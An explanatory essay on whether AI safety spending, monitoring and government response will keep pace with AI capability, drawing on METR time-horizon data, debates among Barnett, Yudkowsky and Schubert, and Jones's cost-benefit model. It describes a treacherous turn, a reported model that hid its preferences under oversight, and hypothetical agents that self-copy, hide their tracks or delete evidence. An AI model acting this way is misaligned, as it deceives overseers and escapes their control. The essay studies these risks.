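# Will investment in AI alignment and monitoring keep pace with AI capability, and what does that do to the risk of catastrophe?

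## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, carry out parts of scientific research and operate computers with little supervision. Some researchers, including people who build these systems, fear that later systems could do enormous harm by pursuing goals their makers never intended. The worst outcome they discuss is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. A related fear is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future against human wishes, with or without extinction.

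The risk of catastrophe depends partly on the technology and partly on what people do about it. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, can spend more or less on making them safe. Governments can set rules early, late or never. The question is whether these efforts will keep pace with capability, meaning what AI systems can do.

Two well-informed people can agree about future AI capability and still disagree widely about the risk. Suppose both expect machines to outdo people at nearly all mental work by 2050. One expects accidents along the way to frighten developers and voters, so that strict testing is routine by then and dangerous systems stay switched off. The other expects companies to cut testing short to stay ahead, and governments to act years too late. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute found that worried and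 sceptical forecasters both thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, but that differing expectations about how people would respond to it were one of several main sources of their disagreement.

### Five terms

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. For example, a shop's chatbot may learn in training that reassured customers give high ratings, and start promising refunds the shop does not offer. Changing the training so that the chatbot stops doing this is alignment research.

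Monitoring means watching what AI systems do, in tests and in use, so that people can notice and stop dangerous behaviour. An office that lets an AI agent send email might run a second program that reads each message and holds back any that contains a password.

Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that someone spends, and the delay they accept, to reduce the risk from AI. It includes alignment research and monitoring. If a company finishes a model in March but releases it in May because its testers wanted more time, the two months of sales it gave up are also an investment in safety.

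A response is anything developers, governments or the public do because they see a danger from AI. If a tutoring program gives children harmful advice, the parents' complaints, the school's decision to drop the program and the regulator's inquiry are all responses. Not all safety investment is a response, since a developer may stop a chatbot from making false promises only because customers dislike them.

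A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI event, short of catastrophe, that shows people a danger is real. For example, a bookkeeping agent told to cut costs might cancel a firm's fire insurance and delete the confirmation email. This would be a warning shot if the owner found out before there was a fire.

### Growth, speed and aim

People who argue about whether safety will "keep up" often run three questions together.

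Whether investment keeps pace involves three questions. The first is whether effort grows at all. A hypothetical developer that raises its safety staff from 50 to 100 in a year has clearly increased its effort. The second, which is harder to settle, is whether effort grows as fast as the danger. If the same developer's systems progressed that year from hour-long tasks to day-long ones, and customers began to run ten times as many of them unsupervised, each member of the safety staff may have more to check than before. The third is whether the effort addresses the most serious dangers. The 50 new employees might all work on rude or false answers while the serious danger lay in agents that conceal what they are doing.

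Optimists who point to rising safety budgets and pessimists who point to a widening gap between safety and capability may therefore both be right. What the money is spent on matters most where commercial and safety motives differ. Developers have good business reasons to make a chatbot pleasant and accurate, but much weaker ones to look for a fault that no customer would notice until it was too late.

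### A formula for the total risk

A standard rule of probability ties the expected response to the overall risk:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(r) × P(catastrophe | r), summed over every response level r

Here r is a level of response, P(r) is the chance that the world ends up at that level, and P(catastrophe | r) is the chance of catastrophe if it does. The levels must cover every possibility without overlapping. r is the level in place when systems become dangerous, so an excellent law that takes effect two years too late counts as "weak".

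As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5% under a strong response and 40% under a weak one. If a strong response has a 20% chance, the total risk is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 40% = 33%. The table shows how the total risk falls as the chance of a strong response rises, and includes a variant in which a strong response helps much less.

| Chance of a strong response | Total risk (5% if strong, 40% if weak) | Total risk (30% if strong, 40% if weak) |
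| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 33% | 38% |
| 50% | 22.5% | 35% |
| 80% | 12% | 32% |

In the middle column, every ten points of added confidence in a strong response lowers the risk by 3.5 points. Two people who disagree only about how likely a strong response is could put the risk at 33% and 12%. In the right-hand column, the same difference in confidence changes the risk by only six points, because a strong response achieves little even if it happens. So we need to find out both how likely a strong response is and how much difference it would make.

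The conditional term, P(catastrophe | r), can be higher for a strong response than for a weak one even when the strong response reduces the risk. People respond most when danger looks worst, so strong responses may be more common where the danger is greater. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI is equally likely to prove hard or easy to control. A strong response cuts the risk from 60% to 30% in the hard case and from 5% to 1% in the easy case. Suppose also that people respond strongly in 80% of hard cases but only 20% of easy ones. The risk is then about 24% given a strong response and 16% given a weak one. Anyone who gives a probability "if governments act" should therefore say whether they mean *if we learn that governments acted* or *if we get governments to act*.

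### How fast capability is growing

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the speed of AI progress determines how quickly the risks increase. That speed is therefore a natural standard for judging whether responses to the risks are keeping up, although danger need not rise at the same rate as test scores.

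The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first times skilled professionals on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that links each agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. One can write the curve as

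P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks lengthen, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half. A two-hour horizon thus describes tasks that take a person two hours. It does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

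*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure and reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, before correcting its method in March, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest measurements, which date from November 20 and use longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time was roughly 3.6 months.

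A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold in a year, while one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold. If the faster rate held, the horizon would grow about a hundredfold in the two years it might take to draft a law and bring it into force.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The 2026 analysis did not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time itself. The same proportional increase in the horizon may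 also be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI systems barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A more serious doubt is whether METR's results carry over to ordinary work. Its tasks mostly come with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and they suit a newcomer to the project. When METR gave models a task that called for judgment, designing new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents working alone inside the company completed 46% of research tasks of two to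 four hours in October, up from 23% in March. That is rapid improvement, but the tasks that agents complete about half the time would still take a person only a few hours, far short of a week.

The gap is wider at a stricter standard. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam calculated from company data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. For OpenAI, he found that extrapolating from benchmarks gave a figure 33 times as long. That is about five doublings, so if agents were improving at real work at METR's latest rate, they would reach today's extrapolated figure in about eighteen months. Naam argues that they are improving more slowly, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much less than the extrapolations between June and October. Five months is a short record, and his figure for OpenAI includes his own adjustment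 for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines nearly 40 benchmarks into one score. The research organisation Epoch AI built it to follow trends over longer periods than a single test allows, since the best models eventually score close to full marks on any one test. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a five-point rise corresponds to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's own figure. The match is only weak confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

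The index has some of the same blind spots as the time horizon. Epoch AI found that progress sped up during 2024, mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

Whether progress is speeding up again is in dispute. METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Their main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other developers'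 models are included (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen more mildly, by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 (iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 2026). It is safer to assume that growth at the frontier is fast and fairly steady, but there is a real possibility that it is accelerating.

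Readers of this evidence draw very different conclusions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now expects an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems, in 2027. It adds that most people who share his concerns still think the extreme dangers are more likely a few years away.

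Safety work at OpenAI is one example of a response to set against this pace. The working weeks that its researchers documented on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and OpenAI reports that growth picked up after it responded to a July security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a steady rate, that is a doubling about every ten months, against 3.6 months for the time horizon. But a week of safety work and an hour of task length have no common unit, and the human weeks leave out any safety work the agents did themselves. The figures show that safety work grew at one company, but not whether it grew fast enough or was aimed at the right problems.

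### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models start from assumptions about what developers gain by being first and what safety costs them, and derive what a self-interested developer would do. They can show why companies that all fear a disaster might still spend too little on preventing it, and what would change that. The probabilities they produce are no more reliable than the payoffs they assume.

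Experiments can separate cause from effect. Researchers can pay volunteers to play a game in which caution costs money, and vary the rules to see what makes people careful. Engineers can test whether monitoring catches a misbehaving system, which helps show how much a strong response would help. But the games have small stakes, and the engineering tests use weaker systems than the ones people fear.

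Historical cases involve real stakes and real delays. They can show how long societies took to act on earlier hazards and what finally moved them to act, which helps in estimating P(r). But there are few such cases, and a hazard that did not grow while legislators debated it is a poor guide to one that may grow tenfold in a year.

Spending data show fairly directly whether investment in safety is growing, but very little about what the money is meant to achieve, because companies decide for themselves what to label as safety. A company's conduct, such as delaying a profitable product, is better evidence of its priorities than its budget or promises. But a delay only shows how the company has responded to the pressures it has faced so far, and outsiders often depend on its own account of why it waited.

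Only conditional forecasts, which are probabilities people give assuming some other event happens, directly estimate P(catastrophe | r). Forecasters can build a track record on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has one on human extinction. A forecast of extinction is therefore best read as a careful opinion, and its reasons deserve as much attention as the number.

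## The argument that visible danger brings a response

The philosopher Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argued that forecasters too often assume people will not try to prevent a disaster they could have seen coming. He called this mistake "sleepwalk bias". His examples include Marx's belief that ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution, and fears about the Y2K computer bug. If people who forecast AI catastrophe make the same mistake, their estimates of the risk are too high.

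Schubert suggested two causes. One is that it is easier to extend a trend than to work out how people will interrupt it. The other is that people confuse warnings with predictions. A warning describes what will happen if nobody acts, while a prediction is what the speaker would bet on after allowing for everything people are likely to do. An engineer who says that a bridge will fall within five years may be giving a warning. If asked to bet, she might put the chance at 1%, because she expects the city to repair it. In the formula for total risk, her warning corresponds to P(catastrophe | no response), and her prediction corresponds to the sum over every level of response.

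Schubert called the bias a reason to worry "somewhat less" about existential risk, and said that other considerations might outweigh it. People who study these risks for a living may already have corrected for it, or even overcorrected. When a commenter listed disasters that people did sleepwalk into, such as the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis, Schubert replied that he had never denied such cases and claimed only that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens. The bias is plausible, but nobody in the discussion had the representative sample of past predictions and outcomes needed to measure it.

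In response to comments, Schubert listed circumstances in which sleepwalking is more likely. The disaster may come too fast, be hard to observe, or seem less pressing to voters than their immediate concerns. Conflict or free-riding may stop people from acting together. The problem may also prove technically harder than expected. He suspected that forecasters do too little to separate such cases from the rest, and concluded that each risk needs its own analysis.

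### Barnett's case for an attentive humanity

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, the AI researcher Barnett (2023) made a detailed argument of this kind about AI. He began by identifying a premise in many stories of AI catastrophe, which he called "the assumption of an inattentive humanity". In these stories, people do little about the danger until it is too late, unless a small circle of worried researchers saves them. In a 2022 scenario by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI-designed virus kills about a thousand people and an AI model tries to escape its data centre, but the public forgets each event as quickly as it would forget an oil spill.

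Barnett thought the events of 2023 disproved this premise. That year, the US issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain hosted a summit, Congress held hearings, an open letter called for a pause, and leading scientists signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. AI got this much attention when it had done little harm and barely affected the economy, so he reasoned that it would get more as it grew more powerful.

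The signatures on the extinction statement show broad concern about AI, but less agreement about the worst outcome than the headlines suggested. The security expert Schneier signed the statement, but wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had read it as saying that AI was a serious risk that did not call for panic.

Barnett gave three reasons to expect the attention to last:

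- People think ahead, and they often, though not always, listen to well-informed experts.
- Capability will grow continuously and noticeably over years, so researchers can study failures in weaker systems first.
- Safety, including not being killed by AI, is a natural thing to care about.

The second reason matters most, because the other two largely depend on it. The third is true but may have less effect than Barnett hoped. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which the Social Change Lab had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. The readers may well have cared about extinction but doubted that it was likely or that they could do anything about it. Even so, politicians who wait for pressure from voters may face little pressure over extinction.

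Barnett also made a forecast that events can test. He put the chance at 60–90% that the United States would adopt, before 2035, safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. He gave examples of what would count. Testers might run a model in a simulated world, or question it after altering its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it "drunk". They might use a second model as a lie detector, look for hidden motives in the model's internal workings, or make many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one would expose the rest. By February 2026, users of the play-money forecasting site Manifold put the chance of such rules at 82%, according to Mantic's *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*

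Matthew Barnett's main worry was that the rules would be bad. He pointed to the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a US law passed with support from both parties. It banned bypassing copy protection even when nobody infringed a copyright, and some critics think it discouraged research on cryptography. In April 2024, in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he went further and said he could hardly name a technology that society currently regulates too little. Nuclear power is a popular example of too much regulation. *Radical Optionality* sets out the argument that heavy rules kept it from replacing dirtier fuels and so caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution.

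Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that synthetic biology was an obvious counterexample, and that AI itself was another. He gave a 3% chance that developers would build, within the year, an AI that could speed up AI research tenfold. He thought the harm if a foreign power stole such a system was reason enough to require very strong security. Barnett's general pattern is also weak evidence about whether governments will prevent a catastrophe, because a government can regulate a technology heavily and still overlook its rarest and worst failure.

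### Why there may be no alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, expects people to keep arguing about the warning signs until it is too late. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from a 1968 experiment by Latané and Darley, in which groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Each person hides their fear to avoid looking foolish, then takes everyone else's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong.

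A fire alarm breaks this deadlock. Yudkowsky thinks the alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody loses face by leaving. He argued that no event would do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He expected warning signs, but thought someone could always explain them away.

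His first reason was that even the people closest to a breakthrough misjudge it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw one. *Don’t Worry – It Can’t Happen* gives another example, an article that dismissed the danger of a uranium chain reaction two years before the Manhattan Project began.

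A second reason was that AI's achievements are ambiguous. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned that AI had progressed, but also that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Later events fit this pattern. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* points out that AI has passed several proposed milestones, including chess, Go and the Turing test, without people generally agreeing that AGI was near.

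Yudkowsky also doubted that people who had ignored the problem would handle it well after a scare, a pattern he called the "law of continued failure". In his example, a country that protects bank accounts with nine-digit passwords will not become good at security after thieves steal a hundred million of the passwords, because a country able to learn that lesson would not have used such passwords.

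In a reply to Barnett, a commenter called SammyDMartin argued that pessimists had misread governments' inaction in 2021. They concluded that governments were incapable of acting, when officials had not yet grasped the evidence and would act once they did. He cited Britain's new AI Safety Institute, which planned to test whether models deceive their operators or copy themselves without permission. This counts against Yudkowsky's prediction that any general panic would focus on relatively trivial dangers.

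So governments did not need a fire alarm to begin acting, but they may still need one before doing anything expensive. Founding an institute costs little and embarrasses nobody. Yudkowsky's argument is much stronger for a decision such as halting a profitable product, because an official who does that on disputed evidence will look foolish if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

Barnett read the fire-alarm essay as part of an older picture of a sudden takeoff. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had imagined a small team in a basement building an AI that could reprogram itself, and whose intelligence would then explode within weeks or hours. Nobody would regulate a hobby that had never hurt anyone, so it makes sense that society does nothing in that scenario. Barnett considers the literal version very unlikely now that AI is a large and public industry. He is right about the basement team, but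 the essay's argument about smoke and embarrassment does not depend on that scenario. A sudden jump could also happen inside a famous company if its AI systems began to do most of its research.

### A large response can miss the hard part

Even a strong response may do little good. Barnett himself said that alignment might be too difficult for any normal amount of regulation to solve, or that regulators might write sloppy rules that skip the difficult parts. When he asked Oliver Habryka which policies would never come about, Habryka named tests that a deceptive model could not fool. Barnett answered that evidence will accumulate as researchers deliberately build deceptive models to study, and that regulators will tighten the rules if the deception proves hard to catch. He later added that how strict the rules are today matters less than whether they can change as people learn more.

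Barnett's forecast could come true even if the risk hardly falls, because it depends on the United States adopting sensible tests for deception, whether or not the tests work. He said himself that none of the methods he listed was foolproof. Greg Colbourn, who thinks catastrophe is the default outcome, also objected in 2023 to where Barnett had placed the burden of proof. Barnett saw no strong evidence that ordinary regulation would fall short, and Colbourn replied that he saw no strong evidence it would be enough.

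Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to spread gradually, make a claim that has a similar problem. They say that extremely strong safety-related limits already slow the use of AI in highly consequential tasks, and cite a sepsis-prediction tool that missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes and disputes the claim. Even if the claim is right about hospitals, a rule about medical devices does not restrain a model that a developer is still training or using for its own research.

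Harrison Durland, who also answered Barnett, accepted that pessimists should change their minds somewhat but feared that governments would delay action, weaken it or direct it at lesser risks. He wanted to know how often a burst of political talk leads to real measures. A weak law may even do harm. The AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* warns against a federal law that requires basic disclosures from companies but stops states from demanding more.

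Some of what Durland feared has since happened. AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (2026) recounts that President Trump overturned the 2023 executive order, Barnett's leading example. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of a Canadian government task force on AI recalls being one of only four people out of thirty who focused on safety. Opinion in Washington then shifted again. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes those who want faster AI development as losing influence, and Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a new executive order and a bipartisan draft law appeared within days of each other in June.

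Barnett expected rules to get stricter and wider as capability grew. Capability kept growing, but political attention rose, fell and rose again. He seems right that governments will not ignore AI forever, but a forecast of the risk also has to allow for dangerous systems arriving while attention is low. Barnett remains hopeful, and more recently wrote that he suspects the transition to AI will be less calamitous than the transition to agriculture, although he granted that people risk losing their way of life.

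### Four conditions

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, said on a Lawfare podcast that people who think we will "muddle through" ought to say how. For visible danger to bring a response in time, four conditions must hold, and each can fail: a harm has to appear early, people have to recognise it as a sign of worse to come, it has to come before the damage is irreversible, and it has to leave enough time to act.

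**Harm shows early.** This assumption fails in a "treacherous turn", where a misaligned AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. Years of good behaviour would then not show that a system was safe, because a misaligned one waiting for its chance would behave the same way. Barnett doubts that any single AI will become strong enough to overthrow governments by surprise. He expects misaligned systems to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people instead. Researchers have already found a current model hiding its preferences when it detected oversight, and MIT AI Alignment built a demonstration for policymakers around that research. The finding makes a treacherous turn easier to imagine, but it also supports Barnett, since researchers caught the behaviour early enough to study it.

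**People see early harm as a sign of worse to come.** Suppose that AI agents leak customer data every few weeks, and each time the company apologises and fixes the fault. After the tenth leak, people may treat such incidents as a normal part of using computers, so that an eleventh, in which an agent deliberately hides its tracks, gets no more attention than the others. In Hobbhahn's scenario, people get used to incidents in this way. Schubert disagreed with it in a comment that Barnett quotes. He argued that people understand oil spills and do not expect them to get steadily worse, but would be far more frightened by harm from a new technology that grows more powerful every year. Both reactions seem possible, and which one occurs may depend largely on whether the early incidents look like the dangerous ones or merely like bad software.

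**The argument assumes that the warning comes before the damage is irreversible.** The simplest way this could fail is that the first serious incident is itself an AI takeover. A slower way is gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. *Defeatism as disempowerment* explains that this can happen without anyone wanting it. A company automates because its rivals do, and a government automates to keep up, so each step makes sense to whoever takes it. A ministry might replace its staff with software one office at a time, and not discover that the software serves the public badly until nobody is left who could do the work without it.

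**There is time to act.** The argument assumes this, but a warning can come before the point of no return and still come too late. Engineers might catch an AI system copying itself to an outside server a year before such systems can survive without human help. Nothing irreversible would have happened yet, but a law that takes two years to pass would pass a year after that point. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni proposed watching for "canaries", early signs that powerful AI is on its way. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a response to his proposal, objects that this works only if there is ample time between the canaries and AGI.

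Preparation can shorten the delay. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* describes a plan to set danger thresholds for automated AI research and to steer companies away from the riskiest work once they cross one. It says the plan will be impossible to carry out unless the government prepares now. *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake*, a Financial Times column reposted by Female Invest, argues that unprepared societies are slow to see the downsides of a technology and slower still to regulate it.

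An incident helps only if it meets all four conditions. If each condition had an 80% chance of being met once the earlier ones were (an invented figure, for illustration), an incident would have a 0.8⁴, or about 41%, chance of meeting all four. With three independent incidents, the chance that at least one does so rises to about 79%, which is why a gradual path with many small accidents is much more hopeful than a sudden one. But real incidents are not independent, so several warnings add less than they do in this example. An AI system good enough to hide its aims once can probably do it again, and a public that ignored the first accident may ignore the third.

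### Forecasts that change what they forecast

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that a forecast of catastrophe can change the risk it describes. People take precautions when experts announce a high risk, which lowers it, and relax when experts announce a low one, which raises it. If climate scientists allow for the policies that their own alarm will produce, their forecasts become milder and the alarm may fade. Schubert thought people might predict disasters outright because a warning about what happens "if no action is taken" is easy to dismiss, since everyone knows that some action will follow.

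The paradox does not always rule out an accurate forecast. Let f be the published forecast and R(f) the actual risk once people have reacted to it. The forecast is accurate if R(f) = f. Suppose, purely for illustration, that

R(f) = 40% − 0.6f

If experts announce a 40% risk, people work hard and the risk falls to 16%. If they announce 5%, people do little and the risk is 37%. Only a forecast of 25% is accurate, because it leads people to do just enough to leave the risk at 25%. A commenter on the essay pointed out that at least one such forecast must exist if the risk changes smoothly with the forecast.

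If people respond only when a forecast reaches some threshold, there may be no single forecast that stays accurate after they respond. Suppose a government acts only when the forecast risk is 20% or more, and the risk is 5% if it acts and 30% if it does not. Any forecast of 20% or more brings the risk down to 5%, and any lower forecast leaves it at 30%, so no single number can be right. A conditional forecast, such as "30% if the government does nothing, 5% if it acts", avoids this problem because it stays true whatever the government decides. It also shows the government what acting would achieve.

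People may do less about a danger if they expect others to deal with it. A company may skip an expensive test because it expects regulators to catch any serious fault, while the regulators assume that no company would release a model it had not tested. Donors and researchers may move to other causes because they believe governments are now managing the risks from AI.

Barnett's advice carries some of this risk. He warned against complacency, but he also urged people worried about AI to spend less effort on getting regulation passed and more on making it good, because he expected substantial regulation to come anyway. He thought impressive language models, not campaigners, had mainly set off the response of 2023. Ulrik Horn suggested in a reply that the campaigners' research institutes had been part of the cause, and that politicians might pay less attention to AI if those institutes lost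 money or staff. He had thin evidence for this, a ranking of think tanks whose method he had not checked. But if Horn was right, Barnett's forecast becomes less likely to come true as more people believe it and turn to other work.

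## How much safety spending would be worthwhile

Safety budgets can grow every year and still be far too small. To judge whether they are large enough, we need some idea of what safety is worth. Under cost-benefit analysis, spending should increase as long as the next dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of protection.

The rule needs a price for reducing people's risk of death. US government agencies use about $10 million per life, a figure known as the value of a statistical life. It measures what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average.

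### Jones's short calculation

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this price to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person (about $85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or nearly 6% of GDP per person (Jones says 5%). He considers 1% a cautious figure. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded.

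Jones compares spending on AI safety with the response to Covid-19. Faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because people stopped travelling, shopping and working as usual. If the risk from AI is at least as large, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. He does not claim that 4% was the right amount, and he points out that the pandemic was short, whereas AI safety would need money for years. Another difference is that people could immediately lower their own risk from Covid-19 by staying at home, which would not protect them from an AI catastrophe.

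The short calculation gives the most it would be worth paying to remove the whole risk. It doesn't account for how much of the risk spending can remove, so Jones built a model that does.

### The model

A typical person has income y, spends x of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. After T years, a one-time danger of extinction either strikes or passes for good. The person chooses x to maximise

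u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction, V is the value of life after the danger has passed, and β discounts the future. Jones sets income to 1, so x is also the share of GDP that goes to safety. Spending lowers the risk according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

The risk with no spending is δ₀, and φ is the share of it that spending can remove. N is the population, and α measures how effective the spending is. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, and even unlimited spending leaves a risk of (1 − φ)δ₀.

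Since α is hard to picture, Jones derives it from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if a country spent its entire GDP on safety for one year. The formula is αN = −T ln(1 − ξ).

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in Jones's simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial extinction risk, δ₀ | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove, φ | 0.5 | 0–1 |
| Share of removable risk that one year's GDP removes, ξ | 0.5 | 0–0.99 |
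| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90–270 |
| Years until the danger, T | 10 | 5–20 |
| How quickly extra consumption loses its value, θ | 2 | fixed |
| Discount factor per year | 0.99 | fixed |
| Weight on future generations | 0 | fixed |

The best level of spending is the one at which a further dollar would do as much good spent on consumption as on safety. In symbols, u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV. With the formula for risk filled in, this becomes

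e^(αNx) = αNφδ₀ × βV / u′(c)

Take the baseline case. With T = 10 and ξ = 0.5, αN is about 6.93. The removable risk, φδ₀, is 0.005. Jones lowers the value of life from 180 years of consumption to 135, because a 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 when the danger arrives, and discounting brings it down to about 122. Since θ is 2, dividing by u′(c) means multiplying by (1 − x)². The condition is then

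e^(6.93x) = 4.23 × (1 − x)²

With no spending, the left side is 1 and the right side is 4.23, so the first dollar buys protection worth $4.23. At 10% of GDP, the sides are 2.0 and 3.4, so more spending is still worthwhile. At 20%, they are 4.0 and 2.7, so spending is too high. The two sides are equal at 15.8%. Spending that share of GDP every year for ten years would lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%.

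| Case | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk that remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| One year's GDP removes 20% of removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| One year's GDP removes 80% of removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57% |
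| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56% |

The worthwhile amount of safety spending falls if safety work is less effective than in the baseline, because a large budget would buy too little protection to justify the money. It also falls if safety work is more effective, because a smaller budget provides enough protection.

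In the model, optimal spending is zero when ξ × T × W is less than roughly 1, where W is the value of removing all the removable risk, in years of GDP. At baseline W is 0.6, so the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If spending could remove only a fifth as much of the risk, or were only a fifth as effective, the product would fall to 0.6 and optimal spending would be zero. It would also be zero if the initial risk were only 0.1%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from the ranges above. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in 33% of runs and at least 1% of GDP in 65%.

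### A problem with the units

These results seem inconsistent with the model's own assumptions. At baseline, spending a full year's GDP removes half of the removable risk. Removing all of that risk is worth 60% of a year's GDP, so removing half is worth only 30%. Yet the model's optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or about 158% in total, for a reduction in risk worth about 40% of a year's GDP.

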